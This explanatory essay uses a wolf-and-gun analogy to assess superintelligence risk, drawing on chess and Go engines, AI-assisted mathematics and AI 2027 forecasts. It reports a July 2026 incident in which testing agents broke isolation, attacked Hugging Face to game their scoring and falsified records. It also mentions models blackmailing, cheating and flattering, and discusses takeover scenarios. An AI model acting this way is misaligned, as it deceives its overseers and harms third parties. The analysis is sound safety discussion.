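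The International Chess Federation uses the difficulty of matching an engine's moves to catch cheats. As *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) explains, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimates, for each position, how likely a player of a given strength is to find the engine's favourite move. He adds up these probabilities and compares the total with the number of engine moves the player made. His system flags a player who is about four standard deviations above the expected number. If the probability were 40 per cent for every move, a player would be expected to match 16 moves out of 40 and would be flagged at 29.

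Still, 40 per cent is far better than random guessing, which would be right about 3 per cent of the time because a typical chess position has about thirty legal moves. Unlike a wolf and a gunsmith, people and engines evidently share many ideas about what makes a good move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* supports this. Researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games.

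The rules of chess probably explain much of this overlap. Both sides have the same pieces and the same goal, so they run into the same problems and often find the same solutions. The spectator's confidence about the winner also depends on the rules, because he knows that the engine plays for checkmate and can make only legal moves. The wolf doesn't know what the man wants or can do.

An Elo gap is also different from a gap between species. A world champion leads a good club player by 800 points too, and can usually explain the loss to the club player afterwards.

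### Starting without a knight or a queen

Humans facing a superintelligence would start with nearly all the factories, soldiers and land. In chess, people can measure how much a head start is worth against greater skill, because the stronger side can begin with a piece missing. Players usually value a pawn at 1 point, a knight at 3, a rook at 5 and the queen at 9.

The developers of Leela trained a special network for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an 18-game match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in which the engine started every game without one of its knights. Each player had fifteen minutes per game, plus ten seconds per move. The engine won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2, for 15 points out of 18. By the Elo formula, a player about 280 points stronger than Lenderman would be expected to get that score against him in ordinary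 games, though 18 games give only a rough estimate.

By the end of 2025, the engine could give up more material. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) claims clear victories over grandmasters in rapid games that the engine started without a rook. In blitz, where players have only a few minutes, a person had to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against the engine when it started without its queen. By then, the engine and its variants had played more than a million games with a handicap.

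These results depend heavily on how much time the players have. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a match at classical speed, in which players have hours rather than minutes, when the engine started each game without one of its knights. According to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, it was fairly close. This isn't a controlled comparison with Lenderman's match, because the players were different and the engine kept improving. But the developers also report that the usual difference between people's results at slow and fast speeds is larger in odds games. A person with an extra knight can often win if he has time to check each move for traps.

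The engine can win these games only if its opponent makes mistakes, because a queen is more than enough of an advantage for anyone who makes none. Someone who secretly consulted an ordinary chess engine would win easily. In 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat an engine that had exchanged its queen for a knight, over thirty games (*Leela odds challenges on Lichess*, 2026). It excluded anyone suspected of using engine help, presumably for this reason. Outside chess, no rule would stop people from using their own AI systems against a hostile one, though they might not be able to trust those systems.

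The games don't show how large a disadvantage in resources greater intelligence can overcome in general. A chess engine that starts without a queen can't buy or borrow one, or persuade a bystander to provide one, and its opponent can't switch it off. In a real conflict both sides would have such options, and chess results can't show which side would gain more from them.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, another Google DeepMind program, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Players had long thought such a move too generous so early in the game, because it gives the opponent territory along the side in exchange for influence in the centre.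 Some commentators suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 probability that a human would play move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Players did not foresee the move, but they could describe its exchange of territory for influence in words they already used. They had misjudged what the exchange was worth. Lee was much closer to Mark Twain in Vinge's example, who could understand the modern world if someone explained it, than to the goldfish, which could not.

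Lee won the fourth game after his move 78, to which AlphaGo had also given a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly and never recovered. The weaker player can evidently surprise the stronger one, which agrees with Yudkowsky's point that an unexpected move is poor evidence of greater intelligence.

To help people picture a superintelligence, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, asks them to imagine moves like move 37 "a trillion-fold" and in many domains at once. He compares the result to how human abilities must look to other primates. But people could understand move 37, and multiplying it would produce more surprises they could understand, rather than the kind of confusion an ape experiences. Still, people wouldn't have time to study a trillion such surprises, and that could leave them nearly as helpless as apes are.

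### What Go players learned from the machines

The year after Lee's defeat, Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to an improved AlphaGo. He said that after thousands of years of human effort, no one had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him and adds that a few months later a newer program, AlphaGo Zero, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him.

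If Ke meant that humans *couldn't* learn what the machines knew, human play should have stayed the same. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first sixty moves of a game. For every move, they had KataGo, a superhuman Go program, choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two. If the estimates were 54 per cent for KataGo's move and 51 per cent for the human's, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

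The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move that departed from every earlier game on record was on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse.

The players had learned to handle changed positions rather than only memorizing what the programs played. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves still showed the improvement. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Players also responded better right after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line, when a memorized sequence would be no use.

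Other things changed in Go after 2016, so the timing of players' improvement doesn't prove that the programs caused it. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Korean players in the army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access improved. Younger players gained more than older ones.

This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine that beats them every time. But the study used a Go program, KataGo, to judge play, so "better" means closer to KataGo's evaluation, and a player can match that evaluation without knowing the reasons for it. The learning also didn't close the gap between people and machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human rating below 3,900 and AlphaGo Zero's at 5,185. Taken at face value, a rating lead of 1,285 points means the human would win about one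 game in 1,600.

However, the ratings describe ordinary play. Amateurs have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into positions where the programs made mistakes a beginner would avoid.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs' moves had in common. In chess, researchers have tried to extract concepts from a machine and teach them to people directly. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not know.

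The researchers first checked whether such ideas were likely to exist by feeding positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games into AlphaZero's network and comparing the activity they produced. In one late layer, the human positions varied in 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's in 8,269, about 5 per cent more. The researchers informally treat these counts as a stand-in for the number of concepts, which would mean that most of what AlphaZero represents also occurs in human play. The counts don't measure how much the rest matters, and missing one idea may be enough to lose a game.

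Schut and colleagues found concepts by comparing the plan AlphaZero chose in a position with worse plans it had considered and rejected. They looked for a pattern in the network's activity that was stronger along the chosen plan. Then they collected other positions in which the same pattern separated good plans from bad ones, so that each concept became a set of chess puzzles with a common solution. In one puzzle, AlphaZero puts a bishop where a black pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the square where a grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defences of Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are worth only 6 points together, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

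Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. They solved a set of puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Three of the players had 12 puzzles in each round, and their correct answers rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they got 25 per cent right before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47 per cent afterwards. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

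Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. No comparison group of grandmasters studied other positions, so the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance. Even after the lesson, four of the best players alive missed more than half of the answers.

The way the concepts were selected is a more serious limit on what the experiment can show about incomprehensibility. Before any human saw the concepts, the researchers tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each one from examples. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and a check for novelty removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every thousand. A candidate could fail for harmless reasons, such as applying to only one position. But a concept too difficult for any human would probably have failed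 too, so the grandmasters would never have seen it.

So the experiment doesn't test Deutsch's universality claim. It does show that people can learn some of what a superhuman machine knows and they don't. It also suggests that the wolf's lack of language matters less than it seemed to, because the grandmasters learned from examples without explanation. They could do so because they already knew almost everything else about chess.

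### Mathematics that people can check

In mathematics, where there is no opponent to beat, a machine's results may concern questions that people have failed to answer for decades. In May 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles with a common side. Erdős conjectured that as the number of points increases, the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

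Ten more results followed in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that each one solves, or makes substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. The problems come from several fields, including geometry, group theory and cryptography (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026). According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the solutions at a total cost of roughly $2,000, at the prices OpenAI charges for an earlier model. People then wrote the papers with the model, which also translated the arguments into a formal language.

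Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone in the audience could check the multiplication in a few minutes, including people who could never have found the factors. When a proof is written formally, a small, simple program can check every step, however long the proof is. A model can't get a false step past the checker, however clever or dishonest the model is, unless the checker itself has a flaw.

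People can confirm and use a result that they could not have produced, whereas a wolf could not check a single step of the theory of the gun even if somebody showed it the whole theory. According to OpenAI, mathematicians have already built on the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. This is a further check of a sort, because errors tend to come to light when other people rely on a result.

Some parts of the checking still need people. A formal proof shows only that a formal statement is true, so a mathematician has to confirm that the statement means what its author says it means. Someone also has to check whether the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had found solutions other people had already published. A proof checker would not have caught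 this, because the proofs were correct. For arguments without a formal version, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

Expert review is slow. If a company published 750 manuscripts without formal proofs, and each took a specialist two weeks to check, one person would need almost 29 years to check them all. A hundred specialists could finish in about fifteen weeks, but few problems have a hundred specialists, and the next set might be larger.

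Checking also works much better in mathematics than in most other fields. Nobody can write a formal proof that a new drug is safe, that an economic reform will succeed or that a plan has no hidden purpose. A drug trial takes years and can only find the kinds of harm that somebody thought to look for. A superintelligence that wanted to deceive people would have more reason to do it in these fields than in mathematics, because people would be less likely to catch it.

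### An incident in July 2026

Chess engines and proof-writing models do roughly what their developers set them to do. But in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, although the company meant to keep them isolated from one another. Without being asked, about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

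Afterwards OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. From these they worked out when the agents made contact, how the agents divided up the work and why they attacked.

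Many of the agents had received impossible tasks because of an oversight, and they tried to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Working together, hundreds of agents did things that none of them could have done alone, but they also misunderstood their own test and put a great deal of effort into getting around one check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

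In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack an "absolutely wild incident". Its scale and the cooperation involved were new to people who study AI, but the motive was not, because they had warned for years that systems might cheat on tests. Although the attack was unforeseen, the investigators could follow what happened once they had the records, and so can a reader with no training in the subject.

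That understanding came late. The attack was over by the middle of July and METR's report appeared on 26 August, so a faster or more harmful attack would have done its damage long before anyone could explain it. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of the evidence was false because the agents under investigation had tried to alter their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages.

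These agents were not superintelligent. They were very good at some things and foolish about others, and investigators could recognize both. The agents had also written down their reasoning in words people can read, which helped the investigators. If a future system left no such record, investigators would have only its actions to go on, like a wolf that hears a shot and sees another wolf fall.

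## Why a general warning does not yield a detailed scenario

Anyone who uses the story of the wolf and the gun to warn about superintelligence will eventually be asked, "How would it happen?" If they name no method, they seem to have no case. But any method they name is one that a human could think of, and the analogy suggests that a superintelligence would probably use something else.

Predicting that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity can be reasonable even without naming a method. Chess spectators can be almost sure that an engine will win without being able to guess its moves. But they know the engine's rating from earlier games, and there is no similar record of superintelligences in conflict with humanity. People who name no method therefore need another reason to expect the machine to win, such as an argument about its goals or resources, and the wolf analogy doesn't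 provide one.

Naming a method can also be reasonable, as long as nobody mistakes it for a forecast. Suppose a person describes a plan that would defeat humanity. A machine that pursued this goal and chose well among its options might use a different plan, but not a less effective one, so people would be no safer. Showing that the plan would work is the hard part, since nobody has tried anything like it.

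### Claws and a beak

The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat uses Bostrom's sparrows to make the complaint in *Fear of an A.I. Pundit*, written just after an open letter urged a pause of at least six months in large AI experiments. The sparrows know roughly what an owl is, so they can easily imagine what its speed, sight and strength would do to them. People who warn about superintelligence, Douthat writes, lack "a clear description of the claws and beak" and offer many uncertain scenarios based on even more uncertain speculation.

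Douthat grants that this uncertainty doesn't make them wrong, and might even be a reason for greater fear. His point is about what moves people to restrain a technology. Governments signed treaties against nuclear tests after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but he finds it hard to imagine persuading anyone to regulate TikTok in 1993. One exception came in 1974, when a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and researchers largely complied although no accident had happened. But the biologists could name specific dangers, such as bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses. The example therefore partly supports Douthat, since a regulator who knows only that something unexpected may happen doesn't know what to forbid.

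Douthat's account of his own work shows why general conclusions are easier to get right. He thinks he predicts large trends fairly well, such as the change in which voters support the Republican Party, but he admits that he is guessing about specific events. He understood the forces behind Donald Trump's rise but still predicted that Trump would not be the party's candidate in 2016. He also doubts that even a superintelligence could foresee political events in detail. If he is right, there is even more reason to doubt the detailed scenarios that humans write about superintelligences, and much less reason to doubt predictions of only a general outcome.

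Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, do describe one way AI could cause human extinction. The middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a story about a fictional AI that wipes out humanity. In *Resources for Part II*, the story's online companion, they write that it "isn't a prediction". Each decision they made in writing it may seem plausible, but after only a few, any particular path becomes very unlikely. They think the outcome is often easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to the same place. Where they can, they give several options in the story to show that none leads anywhere good. Scott Alexander called these caveats appropriate in his review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

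Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the outcome. On another of the book's web pages, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that AI is "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone, though they add that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. Their position is consistent, and it answers the charge that they present fiction as a forecast. But the options in the story show only that the paths they chose to write end badly. A writer who expected people to succeed could write a story whose branches all end well. A December 2025 review in Lawfare lists three questions that affect the outcome and that the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

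### Steps and routes

A particular sequence of events can be improbable even when the outcome it leads to is probable. For example, if a scenario has five independent steps, each with a probability of 0.7, the probability that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A reader who finds every step likely should still expect the scenario as a whole not to happen.

Suppose there are fifty independent routes to the same disaster, each with a probability of 2 per cent. The probability that none of them leads to disaster is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the probability that at least one does is about 0.64. Disaster is then more likely than not, but a prediction that it will come by a particular route would almost certainly be wrong.

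Critics of scenarios tend to use the first calculation and defenders of general warnings the second, but both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful. A machine capable enough to manage the first step of a takeover would be more likely to manage the rest. Suppose the machine is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong machine succeeds at each step with probability 0.95 and a weak one with probability 0.45. The average for each step is still 0.7, but the probability of all five steps is now half of 0.95⁵ plus half of 0.45⁵, or about 0.40. Critics who multiply the averages would get about 0.17.

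The routes may also depend on one another, because all of them may require the machine to have a goal that conflicts with human survival. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it has such a goal, that each route then has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, and that no route succeeds otherwise. Each route has a 2 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 10 per cent, however many routes there are.

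The second calculation also assumes that fifty routes exist. With only five, the probability of disaster falls to about 10 per cent even if they are independent. The wolf analogy provides no way to count the routes. People had guns, poison, traps and disease to use against wolves, but the number of routes open to a machine depends on what people have built, what they have connected to it and how well they guard it. If forty of fifty listed scenarios begin with the same stolen password, the list contains far fewer than fifty separate routes.

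### What detail does to people's judgement

A scenario can never be more probable than a general conclusion that follows from it, because whenever the scenario comes true, the conclusion does too. People often judge otherwise, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in a 1983 paper on what they called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, students read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination. About 85 per cent of 142 students thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

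Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman split 115 analysts into groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States. The second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent, more than three times the first group's 0.14 per cent, although the second event is a special case of the first.

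The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations. A story about superintelligence can similarly seem more believable to readers than the bare statement that people will lose control. But the experiment doesn't show which estimate was wrong. The first group may not have thought of Poland, in which case their estimate was too low and the scenario corrected for that. A scenario can legitimately raise a reader's estimate of the general conclusion by showing her a way it could happen that she had overlooked. She makes a mistake only if she thinks the scenario is more likely than the conclusion.

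The wording of the question also matters. In one of their problems about heart attacks, Tversky and Kahneman asked some people what percentage of men fitted each description and others how many of a hundred men did. The mistake was made by 65 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second. Somebody who has just read a gripping scenario could likewise ask in how many of a hundred possible futures that exact sequence would occur.

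The image in an analogy might also affect people's judgement. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report on rising crime in a fictional city. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same statistics in both versions. Nearly three quarters of those who read about a beast mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with a little over half of those who read about a virus. Hardly any participants thought the metaphor had influenced them.

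Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four experiments in 2014, adding a version without a metaphor, and found that the metaphor did not affect which policies people preferred. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that opinions about crime had changed in the meantime, and reported the effect again with updated materials. The effect is too unreliable to support the claim that a story about a wolf will change a listener's views on policy.

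There is better evidence on which metaphors people already use for AI itself. In *From Tools to Thieves*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 responses from a representative sample of Americans over a year. The metaphors people chose accounted for about a fifth of the differences in how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. But people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors. To test whether the metaphor changes the opinion, researchers would have to compare AI to a wolf for one group, to a golden retriever for a similar group and to no animal for a third, then ask each group what should happen to AI.

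### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, has attracted enough attention for people to check it against events. It describes how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027. In their announcement, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that they were highly uncertain but hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare.

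A loose resemblance between a story and real events is hard to score, so the AI Futures Project mainly scores speed. It compares figures in the story with real ones and calculates a multiplier, which is 1 if reality is on schedule and 0.5 if it is moving half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which gave the first results, put progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, the project had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5. In August 2026 the project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 per cent.

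These are errors of pace, in which things happen much as the story describes, only later. A scenario can also be wrong about what happens and why, and a multiplier on its timeline can't correct that. In the story, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority. The AI Futures Project accepted in August that this didn't seem to have happened. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it in the story, while the AI Futures Project puts the real gap between the leading American companies at two months or less.

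Kokotajlo's method allows for such errors. He first checks whether events are roughly on track or heading in a different direction, and estimates the speed only if they are on track. But the story's own writers make this first check, and they have no fixed rule for it.

FutureSearch, which had contributed more cautious estimates to the original project, ran into the same difficulty when it compared the story with events after a year. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), it lists close parallels, such as a model that became a capable hacker as a side effect of learning to program, but concedes that nobody can measure how many details of a story were right. In the story, some employees who sympathize with AI safety lose their jobs or their influence in May 2027. In February 2026, the US defence secretary declared the company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to do certain kinds of work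 for the Pentagon, and a judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch counts this as a parallel because officials treated a commitment to safety as disloyalty. A stricter grader could count it as a miss because the victim and the date differ from those in the story.

The latest update reversed the earlier conclusion about one part of the pace, how much AI speeds up progress. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less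 than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a factor that high at less than 4 per cent.

A closely related measure, how much AI speeds up research on AI software, had scored far below most of the others in August. One of the graders wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that an earlier low score on it was due less to slow growth than to the graders lowering their estimate of where the measure stood when the story began. A grade can therefore change because the graders have revised their view of the past.

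Outsiders cannot fully check the new estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. In that data, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario projected. Naam and METR may both be right, because systems can improve much faster on well-defined tests than on messy work.

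Lifland and his co-authors now all think that AI will probably be able to take over AI research completely in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability a little below 50 per cent.

The predictions graded so far all cover a period in which people still make the important decisions. The authors know how companies, governments and investors behave, much as a wolf knows how other wolves behave. The chapters in which a superintelligence pursues its own plans can't be graded yet, and success with the earlier chapters is weak evidence for them. *AI 2027* also drew attention partly because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well. He wrote a similar forecast in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and evaluated it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). People are less likely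 to grade scenarios by forecasters whose first attempts failed.

### Whether anything could count against the warning

Some critics have a more basic complaint, that nothing could ever refute a general warning about superintelligence. If they point out that earlier technologies did not bring the disasters people feared, the warning's defenders reply that AI is different. If they point to an obstacle, such as the time experiments take, the defenders reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find a way round it. Because nobody has described the machine fully, the defenders can always give it whatever property their argument needs.

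"AI is different" can be a good reply. Electricity didn't automate scientific research, but nobody had reason to expect it to. Companies are building AI partly for that purpose. The reply is empty only if the speaker can't say which difference matters and what we should expect as a result.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have not made a testable case that current training methods give AI systems preferences alien to ours. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they ask that a theory about current training methods predict something about current systems. Yudkowsky and Soares offer examples, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming tasks or flattered their users. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do all these things, so the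 examples are better evidence of "human drives" than of alien ones.

Barnett and colleagues object even more strongly to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares think a model's friendliness is poor evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by this reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is only partly fair, since we have long experience of coworkers with cookies and none of superintelligences. But they are right that a model's behaviour can't count as evidence for the theory unless different behaviour would count against it. If blackmail by a model makes the theory more probable, then a model that has the chance to blackmail someone and doesn't must make it less probable, at least slightly.

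Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers can study an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, but that their methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between weak and strong enough is so sharp. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily take over the world. If AI systems spend years in that middle range, people can find problems and correct them.

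An engineer has a similar problem when she predicts that a bridge will collapse under a heavier load than any that has crossed it. She can't safely test that prediction, but she can calculate how far the bridge should bend under lighter loads. If it bends much less than that, she has reason to doubt her prediction.

The warning to "expect means you did not think of" can also be tested in less demanding cases. Before each security test, specialists could list every method they think an AI system might use, and seal the list. Suppose a believer in the warning expects a system more capable than the specialists to use an unlisted method in 30 per cent of tests, while a sceptic expects 5 per cent. The probability that twenty independent tests turn up no unlisted method is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, on the believer's view and 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, on the sceptic's. That result would therefore favour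 the sceptic by about 450 to 1. The warning would also lose support if the lists became more complete as the systems became more capable.

The claim that people would lose control is harder to test, but evidence can still count against it. It would become less likely if successive systems surpassed their overseers, had a real opportunity to resist correction and something to gain by resisting, and still accepted correction when they had reason to think nobody was watching. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence for the claim. However, Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score by cheating, among the most plausible risks, so the attack doesn't clearly favour Yudkowsky and Soares's view over theirs.

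Giving a date also makes a warning easier to check. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. He said this in late 2026, and the magazine calls it an outlier. If "reasonable" means 10 per cent, six months without either event would be only weak evidence against the warning, because it implied a 90 per cent chance of that result. But if people repeated the warning every six months for ten years and nothing happened, there would be good reason to think 10 per cent was too high, because at that figure the chance of 20 such periods in a row is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

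### What scenarios are good for

A scenario that is useless as a forecast can still rebut the claim that something is impossible. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 post, replies to sceptics who found it inconceivable that a computer program could defeat humanity. It describes a gradual takeover in which people hand more and more of the economy and the armed forces to machines, and the machines need only improved versions of existing weapons. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they came to rival it in numbers and resources.

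Both arguments avoid the dilemma by giving up the claim that the machine's methods are beyond human imagination. The wolf analogy can't support them, so each step has to be convincing in itself. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* compared such scenarios to exploratory engineering, in which people work out what would be possible under assumptions that almost nobody expects to hold. For example, an engineer can show that a bridge across a strait could stand, even if nobody will ever pay for it.

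Scenarios also show where defences are weak. Another commenter objected that the machines in the post need factories, weapons and laboratories, so people could stop them by keeping control of such equipment. This objection identifies what to guard, though it doesn't refute the scenario. If eight out of ten scenarios pass through the same step, that step is worth guarding even if none of the ten happens as written. But defenders may guard only the steps somebody has written about and miss the others, just as a wolf that stays out of rifle range may still eat a poisoned carcass.

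Planners therefore do better with several scenarios that disagree. Mowshowitz applies this to dates, arguing that a plan is bad if it depends on superintelligence arriving in 2027 or on it arriving later. Plans also shouldn't depend on a single method of attack. A hospital's emergency generator starts whether a storm or a saboteur has cut the power. Offline backups and rehearsed shutdowns could likewise help against many kinds of attack by a machine, including some that nobody has described. They would not help if the machine persuaded the people in charge of the off switch not to use it, so a planner who has read such a scenario might give the switch to several people who don't all talk to the machine.
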